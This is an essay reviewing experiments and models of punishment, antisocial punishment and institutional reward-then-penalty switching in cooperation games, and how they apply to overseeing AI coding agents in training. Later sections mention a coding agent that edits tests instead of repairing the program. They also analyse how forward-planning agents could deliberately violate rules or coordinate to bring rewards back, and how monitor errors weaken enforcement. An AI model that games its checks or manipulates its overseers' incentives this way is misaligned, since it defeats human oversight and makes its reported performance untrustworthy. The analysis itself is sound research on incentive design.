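Cooperators punished defectors more readily when most partners cooperated, as the conformity explanation predicts. But defectors also punished cooperators more readily when most partners cooperated, which contradicts it. If people punished only to enforce conformity, they would also have punished cooperators when most partners defected as often as they punished defectors when most partners cooperated, but they punished the defectors far more.

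A second experiment with 495 people gave the same results. Partners in this experiment could not punish, so participants who punished a cooperator were not taking revenge for an earlier fine. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting against a cooperator is more embarrassing when nearly everyone cooperates, and that some people take their embarrassment out on the cooperator.

The effect of the base rate on antisocial punishment was very small, and the researchers could detect it only because each experiment included more than 12,000 decisions. In the second experiment, the general tendency to punish was also higher when most partners defected, which would have offset part of the difference.

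In the first experiment, defectors met cooperators about equally often in both conditions, so the higher rate of antisocial punishment per encounter was not offset by fewer encounters. Participants cooperated in 70% of rounds when partners cooperated 60% of the time, and in 56% when partners cooperated 40% of the time. They therefore defected against a cooperator in about 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of rounds in the first condition and 0.44 × 0.40 = 17.6% in the second.

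### Does low cooperation cause antisocial punishment, or result from it?

Antisocial punishment is more common in cities where people contribute less (a rank correlation of −0.90), but in the 2024 experiments it increased when cooperation was common. Philippsen and colleagues reconcile these findings by pointing out that a comparison between societies can't show which causes which. Antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation, because people who lose money after contributing have less reason to contribute again. They add that groups may put more pressure on people to conform than pairs do.

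We can test the first part of this with Herrmann and colleagues' results. In the first round with punishment, before anyone had punished anyone, contributions were already lower in the cities that later had more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.78). Punishment received during the game can't explain that initial difference.

Students in those cities don't seem to have been less cooperative in general, since they gave no less than others when nobody could punish. Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between contributions without punishment and antisocial punishment was only about 0.09. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was impossible, but little more than half as much when it was possible.

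So the low contributions appeared only when players could punish, and they appeared immediately. The most likely reason is that players foresaw how others would use punishment. This supports Philippsen and colleagues' explanation, provided the explanation covers expected punishment as well as punishment already received. The result can't show which expectation mattered. Students in Muscat may have feared punishment for contributing, or students in Boston may have been more certain that free-riders would be punished.

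The two studies may also disagree partly because they count antisocial punishment differently. When two players who both gave nothing punish each other, Herrmann and colleagues call it antisocial, because each target gave as much as the punisher. Philippsen and colleagues put this punishment in a separate category, and in their experiments it became less common when most partners defected. Groups with low contributions have more such pairs, so Herrmann and colleagues' method will tend to find more antisocial punishment where cooperation is rare.

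### Fines of unpredictable size

Players in these experiments knew exactly how much a punishment would take away. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, made the amount random for some groups. Their 320 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, each with 10 units per round. In the control groups, each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In the other groups, the computer drew the number from a range of 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6. The average was always 3, so players who cared only about average losses would have had no reason to behave differently.

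| | Always 3 | Anywhere from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a player punished someone in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Units spent on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Units spent on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Players who contributed at least 8 of their 10 units | 62% | 31% |
| Earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |

Players punished more when the fines were unpredictable, but they cooperated less. Many settled on contributing about half their units. A group in which nobody contributed or punished would have earned 10 units per player per round. The groups with the most random fines earned little more than half that.

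Contributions fell as fines became more random, but this link was no longer statistically significant once Salahshour and colleagues accounted for how much punishment of each kind the groups used. They think players who received an unexpectedly large fine felt unfairly treated and became spiteful, although they didn't design the experiment to test this. They also mention an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma study that found no effect of uncertain punishment on cooperation, so the result needs repeating.

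A monitor's false positives also make penalties unpredictable. Salahshour and colleagues consider their result consistent with an experiment by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in which players had inaccurate information about each other's contributions.

### When the lowest contribution decides the outcome

Antisocial punishment also depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared two games in Valencia, in a region where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Players were in groups of four and had 50 units each per round. Every player received twice the group's average contribution in the ordinary public-goods game, and twice the lowest contribution in the weakest-link game.

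Suppose three players give 50 and the fourth gives 10. In the ordinary game the average is 40, so each player receives 80. The low contributor kept 40 and so earns 120, but would earn only 100 by giving everything. In the weakest-link game each player receives 20 and the low contributor earns 60, but would earn 100 by giving everything. A low contributor in the weakest-link game is not profiting from the others' generosity, and punishment pushes them towards a choice that would earn them more anyway.

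Groups played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it, paying 2 units to take away 6.

| | Ordinary game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 53% |
| The same, with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| How often players punished someone who gave less | 48% | 34% |
| How often players punished someone who gave more | 33% | 8% |
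| Groups that earned more with punishment than without | 4 of 15 | 11 of 14 |

Players punished low contributors about equally in the two games (the difference was not statistically significant), but punished high contributors much less often in the weakest-link game. High contributors in that game also kept giving when others gave less, whereas those in the ordinary game cut back.

Groups did about equally well in the two games when nobody could punish, so Fatas and Mateu rejected the idea that the weakest-link game was just easier. The experiment took place in only one city, but the large contrast shows that a society with plenty of antisocial punishment in one kind of task may have little in another.

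### Fines that people treat as prices

A penalty from an institution avoids the problem of players punishing out of spite, but it can still backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how many parents at ten Israeli day-care centres collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine. The number of late parents rose significantly at those centres and did not fall again when the fine ended.

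In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the study with ten centres over 18 weeks, making some changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested. Six centres charged 10 shekels each time a parent was late, and four charged nothing. Late arrivals went up at the six centres and stayed level at the four. At the six, they rose further after the fine ended, which had not clearly happened in the first study.

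There are two main explanations. One is that the fine made extra care into a commodity, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put it in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time. The other, which Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise, is that the fine gave parents information. The original arrangement did not specify what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have worried about something serious. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after it ended.

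The second study also followed individual families and found that those often late before the fine increased their lateness most. If the fine had mainly made punctual parents less conscientious, most of the increase should have come from families that had rarely been late.

Neither study shows that fines in general increase misbehaviour. Each compared only six centres with four, and Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that the standard statistical tests they used were not strictly suitable. The fine was also small. When a French city later fined parents for collecting their children late, lateness fell. The fine there rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and children whose parents were persistently late could lose their place. The city also explained that it was fining parents because their lateness caused trouble for staff. Parents there had less reason to think that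 lateness was cheap or that nobody minded.

Payments for good behaviour can fail in a similar way. Imas (2021), in a chapter on the day-care study, also discusses *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, which Gneezy and Rustichini published in the same year as that study. Together, the two papers show that both rewards and fines can reduce people's motivation to do what the incentive is meant to encourage.

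### Free-riders who reward one another

Rewards can also go to the wrong people. In one of Rand and colleagues' groups, players kept rewarding each other after contributions to the pot had collapsed. Theorists call it antisocial rewarding when non-contributors reward other non-contributors.

*Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015) models a public-goods game in which cooperators and free-riders run separate reward funds. In each group of five, every cooperator contributes 1 unit to a common pot, which is multiplied by *r*. Each member then puts 1 unit into their own side's fund and gets back *s* units if at least one other member of the group is on the same side.

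The simplest version lets anyone meet anyone, and strategies that earn more than average spread through imitation (theorists call this replicator dynamics). If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average earnings minus a free-rider's are

*r*/5 − 1 + (*s* − 1) × [*x*⁴ − (1 − *x*)⁴]

The first part, *r*/5 − 1, is what a cooperator loses by putting a unit into the pot. The rest is the profit from a reward, multiplied by how much likelier a cooperator is than a free-rider to find a partner to share it with. When *r* is 3.5, the difference works out as follows:

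| Share who cooperate | No profit from rewards (*s* = 1) | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.30 | −0.71 | −1.52 |
| 50% | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 80% | −0.30 | +0.11 | +0.92 |

If free-riders can reward each other too, rewards help whichever side is more common, so they are least useful when cooperation is rare. At 80% cooperation, a reward of 2 is enough to make cooperating pay. At 20%, the same reward more than doubles a cooperator's disadvantage, and a larger reward increases it further. At exactly half, the rewards cancel out and free-riders do better because they haven't paid to contribute. Oliver's argument that rewards are cheapest when cooperation is rare assumes that only cooperators receive them.

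Szolnoki and Perc then placed the players on a grid, where they interacted only with their neighbours and copied those who did well. Cooperators now won under many conditions where they had lost before. When *r* was 3.5, increasing the reward was enough to turn a population of free-riders into one of cooperators, even though the free-riders' rewards grew by the same amount.

The grid helps because players need neighbours of their own kind to earn rewards. Cooperators who cluster earn rewards and have a well-filled pot. Free-riders who cluster also earn rewards but have nobody to exploit, and those who spread out to exploit cooperators lose their rewards. When Szolnoki and Perc randomly rewired some of the connections, giving players more distant contacts, free-riders could more easily earn rewards and exploit cooperators at the same time. Cooperators then needed a higher *r* to survive, but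 still a lower one than when any player could meet any other.

dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, objected that these results came from simulations of one particular grid with one rule for copying. They derived conditions for a wide range of population structures, assuming that players' behaviour changes in small steps and that payoffs affect their success only slightly. In their model, larger rewards help cooperators stay common once they are common, but make it harder for them to spread when they are rare. For a large population in which each player has four neighbours and *r* is 3.5, their formula implies that rare cooperators can spread only if *s* is below 1.4, under one standard rule for how players replace one another.

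The two models give different answers on whether interacting only with neighbours is enough to protect cooperation, and no experiment with people has settled the question. In both models, cooperators need to start as the majority when anyone can meet anyone. Dos Santos and Peña argue that cooperation needs further protection, such as letting cooperators give better rewards than free-riders can and keep others out of their fund. An institution that hands out rewards itself can exclude free-riders from the start if it can tell them apart from cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc point out that some species fail to make this distinction and end up rewarding their parasites.

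## A policy that rewards first and penalises later

Oliver's cost arithmetic suggests that an institution should reward cooperators while they are rare and penalise free-riders once most people cooperate. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, worked out when the institution should switch, and compared switching with using either incentive alone. Their results come from a mathematical model and simulations, so they depend on assumptions about how behaviour spreads.

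### How behaviour spreads in the model

Players in the model don't plan ahead, but tend to copy others who earn more. The main version uses replicator dynamics for a very large population, like the simplest model of antisocial rewarding. If *x* is the share of players who cooperate, then

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (cooperators' average earnings − free-riders' average earnings)

The factor *x* × (1 − *x*) makes change slow when either group is rare, because copying requires both a cooperator and a free-rider. If cooperators earn 1 unit more than free-riders, the rate of change is 0.16 when 20% cooperate but only about 0.01 when 1% do. If nobody cooperates, there is no cooperator to copy, so the rate is zero however large the reward. Theorists therefore usually assume that a few players occasionally try a strategy they haven't copied.

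The population stops changing when cooperators and free-riders earn the same. This balance is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the population moves further away.

### Using only one incentive

Oliver kept the size of each reward or penalty constant and asked how the total bill changed. In Chen and colleagues' model the institution has a fixed budget for each group and divides it equally among the players it rewards or penalises, so the size of each incentive changes instead. With a group of ten and a budget of 10 units, the amounts are:

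| Cooperators in the group | Reward for each cooperator | Penalty for each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |

Suppose a player who cooperates ends up 1.5 units worse off than one who free-rides, before any incentive. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) analyses what happens when the institution uses only rewards or only penalties.

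Rewards are large when cooperators are rare, so cooperation spreads. As it spreads, more people share the budget and each reward shrinks. If the groups of ten form at random, the average reward falls to 1.5 when two-thirds of the population cooperates. Cooperation rises below that share and falls above it, so the population ends up with two-thirds cooperators and one-third free-riders wherever it started.

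The average penalty grows as free-riders become rarer, and reaches 1.5 when one-third of the population cooperates. Above one-third, the penalty exceeds what a free-rider saves, so more people cooperate, the remaining free-riders face larger penalties, and eventually everyone cooperates. Below one-third, so many free-riders share the penalty that each is still better off free-riding, and cooperation dies out. Sasaki and colleagues call this a social trap, because a population that starts with few cooperators cannot leave it.

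This difference between rewards and penalties appears only at intermediate budgets. A lone cooperator receives the group's whole budget as a reward, so rewards can get cooperation started if the budget is above 1.5. They can keep all ten players cooperating only if each player's share is above 1.5, which requires a budget above 15. With penalties, a budget above 1.5 can deter a lone free-rider among cooperators, but making free-riding unprofitable when everybody does it requires more than 15.

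Sasaki and colleagues get the same pattern if the institution makes an example of one free-rider instead of dividing its budget, because each free-rider is less likely to be chosen when there are many. They mention the old navy, where the slowest sailor was liable to be beaten. The pattern also holds if each penalty leaves officials less time to find other free-riders.

Sasaki and colleagues found that penalties alone can get a population out of the trap if people are allowed to stay out of the joint project. When most participants free-ride, players earn more by staying out, so they leave, and cooperators can then do well among the few who come back. In the example, a budget just above 1.5, instead of 15, would eventually be enough for full cooperation from any starting point, though the population may first swing sharply between cooperating, free-riding and staying out. Letting people stay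 out made little difference to how well rewards worked. An overseer whose agents can't opt out needs another way to get cooperation started.

### Rewards that start cooperation and then disappear

In Hilbe and Sigmund's *Incentives and opportunism* (2010), rewards come first and punishment later even though no institution decides on that order. The model builds on work by Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), who studied rewards and punishment separately and found that neither produced cooperation by itself, but either one could once players had reputations, as Hauert (2005) explains in *Reward & Punishment*. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak assumed that players would respond to incentives, while Hilbe and Sigmund asked whether such players would evolve, and which incentive would last if both were available.

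In the main example, players meet in pairs, and one player, the donor, can give up 1 unit so that the other, the recipient, gains 4. The recipient can then give up 2 units to add 2 to the payoff of a donor who helped, or to take 2 from a donor who refused. Some donors are opportunists, who help if they know the recipient uses incentives and refuse if they know the recipient doesn't. When they know nothing about the recipient, some opportunists help and others refuse.

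Suppose nearly everyone is an opportunist who refuses to help when unsure, and donors know the recipient's reputation 20% of the time. A recipient who rewards help receives it in 20% of encounters and keeps 4 − 2 = 2 units each time, for an average of 0.4. A recipient who punishes refusals also receives help in 20% of encounters and keeps all 4 units, but loses 2 units punishing each refusal in the other 80%, for an average of 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8. A recipient who does neither averages 0, so players who reward can spread while players who punish die out.

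Once most players help by default, those who reward spend 2 units in nearly every encounter, while those who punish rarely have to spend anything on punishment. Players who punish still collect rewards when they help, so they earn more than players who reward and gradually replace them. Hilbe and Sigmund's populations mostly ended up with players who punished refusals and who helped unless they knew they could refuse without being punished.

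Rewards mattered most when players knew little about each other. When they knew nothing, a simulated population of 100 needed about 500 random changes of strategy to leave the uncooperative state if rewards were possible, and almost 500,000 if only punishment was. In very large populations, punishment alone made cooperation more likely once players knew at least a third of their partners' reputations. With rewards available too, cooperation became the usual outcome once they knew a quarter.

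In this model, players stop giving rewards even when a reward gives the recipient more than the giver loses and everyone would be better off if the rewards continued. The players in Rand and colleagues' experiment, however, kept rewarding each other. Hilbe and Sigmund explain this by saying that people who don't get a reward they expected feel cheated and stop rewarding whoever withheld it. Their model leaves this out because its players respond only to whether someone helped.

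### Deriving the switching rule

An institution can deliberately choose the order of rewards and penalties. To find the best time to switch from one to the other, let *n* be the number of players in a group and *d* the budget per player, so the group's budget is *nd*. Each unit spent on rewards raises the recipients' earnings by *a*, and each unit spent on penalties lowers the free-riders' earnings by *b*.

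Start with the average reward. A randomly formed group contains nobody to reward with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ, so the institution spends an average of *nd* × [1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ] per group on rewards. A group has *nx* cooperators on average. Dividing the spending by the number of cooperators and multiplying by *a* gives

average reward = *a* × *d* × [1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ] ÷ *x*

The same steps for free-riders give

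average penalty = *b* × *d* × [1 − *x*ⁿ] ÷ (1 − *x*)

*The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) uses the same formulas with *a* and *b* both equal to 1.

Now suppose that the institution spends a share *w* of its budget on rewards and the rest on penalties. A player who cooperates gains a reward and avoids a penalty, so the total incentive to cooperate is

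*w* × average reward + (1 − *w*) × average penalty

This is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed the larger one. The institution therefore gets the strongest incentive by spending everything on whichever is larger at the time. A gradual move from rewards to penalties would give a weaker incentive than a sudden switch, except at the point where rewards and penalties are equally strong.

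The average reward falls and the average penalty rises as *x* increases, so they are equal at only one value of *x*. The institution should reward cooperators below that value and penalise free-riders above it. If a unit spent on either has the same effect (*a* = *b*), the formulas are mirror images, so the switch comes at 50%.

The budget multiplies both sides of the comparison, so a richer institution should switch at the same point as a poorer one. What a player saves by free-riding doesn't enter the comparison either. The relative strength of the two incentives does matter, and Chen and colleagues think penalties are often the stronger in practice. For groups of ten, the formulas give these switching points:

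| Effect of one unit spent on penalties, compared with rewards | Share of cooperators at which to switch |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 1.5 times as large | 40% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Three times as large | 24% |

For groups of about this size or larger, the switching point is close to *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In the example with a budget of 10, switching at 50% gives the best of both incentives. The policy is weakest at exactly 50%, where the average incentive is about 2 units, and even this is more than the 1.5 that players save by free-riding. The long-run share of cooperators under each policy is:

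| | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Penalties only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch at 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A budget of about 7.5 would be enough for the switching policy to reach full cooperation from any of these starting points. Rewards or penalties alone would need 15 to guarantee the same.

In this game, free-riding saves a player the same amount however many others cooperate. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) covers games in which the saving depends on what others do, and finds that incentive costs can follow quite different patterns. The switching point would stay the same in such games, because the saving cancels out of the comparison, but a budget large enough at 50% might no longer be enough at other percentages.

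### Results and costs in the simulations

In Chen and colleagues' main example, players are in groups of five and each saves 0.6 units by free-riding. Rewards or penalties alone guarantee full cooperation only with a budget of more than 0.6 per player. By their formula, the switching policy needs about 0.31. If penalties are 1.5 times as effective as rewards, penalties alone need 0.4 and the switching policy needs about 0.25.

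They also added up what the institution spends on two tasks. The first is to bring about full cooperation when a single cooperator appears among free-riders, and the switching policy was the cheapest way to do this. The second is to restore full cooperation when a single free-rider appears among cooperators. For this task, the switching policy cost about as much as penalties alone, while rewards alone cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much, because the institution had to keep paying every cooperator. That ratio would be smaller in a smaller population. The grid that Chen and colleagues also simulated had a population of 10,000.

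The formulas help explain why switching is cheaper. When 1% of the population cooperates, only about 10% of ten-person groups contain anybody to reward, so the institution leaves most of its reward budget unspent. Penalties would use the full budget in practically every group at that level of cooperation. At 99% cooperation, the institution leaves most of its penalty budget unspent. Near 50%, nearly every group contains both cooperators and free-riders, so either incentive uses the whole budget.

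Chen and colleagues also put players on a grid where they interacted only with their neighbours. In each neighbourhood of five, the institution chose rewards or penalties according to how many players cooperated. With a single initial cooperator and a budget of 0.22 per player, rewards alone spread small clusters of cooperators across the grid but never removed the free-riders. The switching policy reached full cooperation with the same budget. Penalties alone also reached full cooperation in a simulation with a budget of 0.75.

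At first, rewards let scattered cooperators on the grid survive. Once cooperators formed a majority in a neighbourhood, the institution began to penalise the free-riders there, and the clusters of cooperators grew into solid blocks. The institution did better using this local information than using the share of cooperators in the whole population. A training team could face a similar choice if its coding agent complied on 95% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. The overall rate might be well above 50%, and a team that relied on it would apply penalties to the hard tasks, where rewards would have a stronger effect.

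The advantage of switching held in many variations, including larger neighbourhoods, smaller populations, different rules for copying, and players who paid for the institution themselves. Chen and colleagues also tried dividing the budget according to the share of players who cooperated, so that if 30% cooperated, 30% of the budget went on rewards. Each cooperator then gains the same amount however rare cooperators are. On the grid, this cost more than switching and worked under fewer conditions.

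*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) adds players who change strategy at random, which keeps a few free-riders in the population whatever the institution does. With a large enough budget, more than half the population cooperates under any of the incentives. Cooperation is highest under penalties, lower under a mixture and lowest under rewards. This is consistent with the switching rule, since penalties are the stronger incentive when more than 50% cooperate.

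People in experiments also tend to start with rewards and move on to punishment, but Chen and colleagues don't count this as support for their policy. Those players usually switched to punishment as contributions fell, which is the wrong time in the model, because a fixed budget split among many free-riders leaves the smallest penalty for each. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the players were making a mistake or responding sensibly to something the model leaves out.

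### If the overseer misjudges the base rate

To follow the rule exactly, the overseer has to know what share of agents cooperate. How much an error in that estimate matters depends on the size of the budget. With 10 units per group, rewards increase cooperation when fewer than 67% of agents cooperate, and penalties increase it when more than 33% do. The overseer can therefore switch anywhere between 33% and 67% and still reach full cooperation, though more slowly than by switching at 50%.

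Outside that range the policy gets stuck. If the overseer switches to penalties at 25% cooperation, the penalties are still too small to work, so cooperation falls and the overseer goes back to rewards. Cooperation then rises again, and this cycle keeps it at around 25%. If the overseer waits for 80%, it never switches, because rewards alone can't raise cooperation above 67%.

With a budget of 8 units per group instead of 10, the overseer has less room for error and must switch from rewards to penalties when the base rate is between about 47% and 53%. An overseer who is unsure of the base rate may do better with a larger budget, even if the smaller one would be enough in theory.

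### If the monitor makes mistakes

In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues assume that the institution always knows who cooperated. They also simulated errors by the players and by the institution, and the switching policy still did better than the alternatives. Large errors could change this result, especially if the monitor misses many violations during the reward stage.

Suppose the overseer rewards agents that the monitor doesn't flag and penalises those it does. The groups and budget are the same as before. The table shows how much better off an agent is, on average, if it complies than if it violates the rules, before counting the 1.5 units it saves by violating them.

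| Monitor | Rewards, when 5% comply | Penalties, when 95% comply |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Catches 95% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of compliant agents | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Missed violations weaken rewards more than penalties. When 95% of agents violate the rules and the monitor misses 40% of them, violators receive most of the reward budget. The advantage of complying then falls to 1.4 units, less than the 1.5 units an agent saves by violating the rules, so cooperation never starts. The same monitor is accurate enough for the penalty stage.

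An overseer relying on this monitor would also misjudge when to switch. The monitor flags half the agents when 83% are violating the rules, so an overseer who treated the share flagged as the share violating would believe that 50% were complying when only 17% were.

False positives mainly weaken penalties, although the penalties in the table remain large enough to work. The fixed budget helps because, as violations become rarer, the overseer divides the same total among fewer agents, so each penalty grows. A real overseer might set a maximum penalty, particularly if some of the agents it penalises are innocent. Sasaki and colleagues found that a cap did not qualitatively change their results, but they did not combine the cap with false positives.

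### If agents can see the switch coming

Agents who plan ahead might have a reason to misbehave so that the rewards return, unlike agents who copy whatever behaviour currently has the highest payoff. Suppose that each agent loses 1.5 units by complying and gains nothing from the others' compliance, and that the overseer switches at 50%. If all ten comply, nobody receives a reward, so each loses 1.5 units. If only four comply, the overseer gives each of them 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 units, for a net gain of 1 unit, and the other six lose nothing. All ten are better off than if they had all complied.

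The agents would have to coordinate to keep this up. Each of the six would be tempted to comply as well, because it would receive a reward of 2 units and lose only 1.5 by complying. In a very large population, a single agent's choice could not change the overall rate enough to affect the overseer's decision.

A coding agent in training is in a different position, because it produces all 1,000 episodes and so determines the base rate itself. If the training team scores each episode separately, the agent gets no credit for rewards that a violation brings back later, so it has no direct incentive to break the rules to restore them. It would have that incentive if the training also credited each episode with rewards from later ones.

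The overseer could remove this incentive by promising never to go back to rewards. But if cooperation later fell below one-third for some other reason, penalties from the same budget could not restore it, and the overseer would have to find more money or break the promise.

The policy can also work better when people expect the switch to penalties. Chen and colleagues suggest that a leader introducing an unpopular rule might first reward people who follow it voluntarily, and make it compulsory once most people do. People who know that the rewards will end and penalties will follow have a reason to comply early rather than hold out. The model doesn't include this effect, so it may understate how well the policy works with people who can plan.

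### Rewards that shrink as cooperation grows

An institution could also keep using rewards and adjust their size. *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (Hua and Liu, 2023) gives the example of a city that rewards residents for helping to clean up litter. If few people take part, the city raises the reward. As more people join, it cuts the reward to stay within its budget.

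In their model, the institution raises the strength of the reward in proportion to *u* times the share of free-riders, and lowers it in proportion to the share of cooperators. The two adjustments cancel out when *u* × (1 − *x*) = *x*, which gives

*x* = *u* ÷ (*u* + 1)

If the institution reacts twice as strongly to free-riders as to cooperators (*u* = 2), the population can settle at two-thirds cooperators. Holding it at 90% would require a *u* of 9. An institution that cuts rewards whenever cooperation rises can leave some free-riding in place, because it stops adjusting before everyone cooperates.

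Full cooperation is possible in the model if the smallest reward the institution allows is worth more than a player saves by free-riding. In one of Hua and Liu's examples, players save 0.4 units by free-riding and the smallest reward is 0.5 units each, so everyone cooperates, but the institution has to keep paying all of them.

Adjusting enforcement can also make cooperation unstable. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies enforcement that becomes stricter when free-riding spreads and relaxes when cooperation is common. Under some conditions, cooperation and enforcement rise and fall in cycles, similar to those Oliver described in law enforcement.

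### A model in which rewarding cooperators made no difference

A more recent model seems to contradict the first half of the switching policy. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had 10,000 players on a grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 3 units each, and two free-riders earned 1 each. If only one player cooperated, the free-rider earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

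The population began with equal numbers of free-riders and three kinds of cooperator. Plain cooperators only cooperated, peer punishers also paid to punish free-riders, and peer rewarders also paid to reward cooperators. An institution could then add 1 unit per interaction to the earnings of whichever kinds it chose, or take 1 unit away.

When the institution rewarded only plain cooperators, cooperation was no higher than with no institution, and in some simulations it declined faster. Rewarding both peer punishers and peer rewarders produced the most cooperation of any reward policy. Penalties helped only if free-riders were among the targets, and penalising free-riders alone was the most effective penalty.

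The size of the reward explains part of this. A player with a cooperative neighbour earned 5 units by free-riding and 3 by cooperating, so a reward of 1 unit covered only half the difference. The reward also stayed at 1 unit however rare cooperators became, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model a lone cooperator would have received the group's whole budget.

Another problem was that the institution rewarded plain cooperators, who already benefited from the efforts of peer punishers and peer rewarders without punishing or rewarding anyone themselves. With this added advantage, they could displace the players who were holding free-riders back. In the simulations that Nguyen and colleagues followed over time, extending rewards to plain cooperators consistently lowered cooperation.

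Something similar happens in Szolnoki and Perc's *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010), which has peer rewarders but no institution. With moderate rewards, peer rewarders could drive out free-riders. Larger rewards also allowed cooperators who gave no rewards to spread among the rewarders, and free-riders then came back to exploit these cooperators. Free-riders disappeared again only when rewards were larger still.

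In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, penalising free-riders beat rewarding plain cooperators because the penalty helped all three kinds of cooperator against free-riders, while the reward helped only one. This does not show that penalties work better than rewards in general. Players decide whom to copy by comparing earnings, so taking 1 unit from every free-rider has exactly the same effect on behaviour as giving 1 unit to every cooperator of any kind.

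In some of these simulations, both incentives were too small to have much effect. When peer incentives cost 0.6 units and changed the target's earnings by 3, the best penalty policy kept less than a third of the cooperation the population started with. The results also differed when any player could meet any other. Rewarding plain cooperators then moved the population towards cooperation, although full cooperation was not stable. In that analysis, when only plain cooperators and free-riders were present, the reward exactly cancelled what a player saved by free-riding.

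The switching rule therefore works only if the rewards are large enough when cooperators are rare. An overseer who gives a fixed reward for each compliant episode gets Oliver's savings at low compliance, but not the larger incentive that Chen and colleagues' policy relies on. To provide that incentive, the overseer would have to use the savings to raise the reward for the few compliant episodes.

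### The policy with the most cooperation may not leave people best off

Chen and colleagues judge policies by how much cooperation they produce and how much the institution spends. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), much the same team that built the co-evolution model, instead measure what everyone earns minus what the institution spends. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, they show that the best incentive on this measure can differ from the one that produces the most cooperation or costs the least, and that sometimes it is best to use no incentive.

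Penalties also destroy money that rewards would only transfer. In the group of ten with eight cooperators, spending the budget of 10 on penalties costs the institution and the two free-riders a total of 20 units. The switching rule would still choose penalties because they give players a much stronger reason to cooperate. Whether that leaves people better off depends on how soon the last free-riders start cooperating.

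## How training algorithms weight rare successes and rare failures

When violations are very rare, how much a single penalty changes the coding agent's behaviour depends on the training algorithm.

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as solving maths problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass tests. The model produces several answers to the same task, and a checker scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. An answer can be anything the checker can score, including an agent's whole attempt to repair a program.

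### The baseline separates rewards from penalties

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, makes an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. Most versions first subtract a baseline, often the model's average score, from each answer's score. The result, called the advantage, is how far the answer scored above or below the baseline.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that an action with a positive return becomes less likely if the expected return was higher, and that an action with a negative return can become more likely if results are usually worse. If a coding agent averages 8 points, a repair worth 5 points is below average and becomes less likely. If it averages −8, a repair worth −5 is above average and can become more likely.

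Adding the same constant to every score has no effect on the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any change that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely by the same total. A bonus of *c* for every answer, whatever its quality, therefore contributes

*c* × (sum of the changes in all the probabilities) = *c* × 0 = 0

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the full proof and credits it to Williams. If every episode is either compliant or a violation, a reward of 2 for compliance has the same average effect on the agent, in both direction and strength, as a penalty of 2 for violations. Oliver's rational person was also indifferent between the two.

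Individual updates can still differ a lot. Suppose an agent has only two options, repairing the program or editing the tests, and repairs the program 10% of the time. Training adjusts one number, the logarithm of the odds that it repairs. A reward of 1 for repairs raises that number by 0.9 in one episode in ten and leaves it unchanged in the rest. A penalty of 1 for edits raises it by 0.1 in nine episodes in ten and leaves it unchanged in the other. Both raise it by an average of 0.09 per episode, but the penalties do so much more steadily. If the agent repaired the program 90% of the time, the rewards would produce the steadier change.

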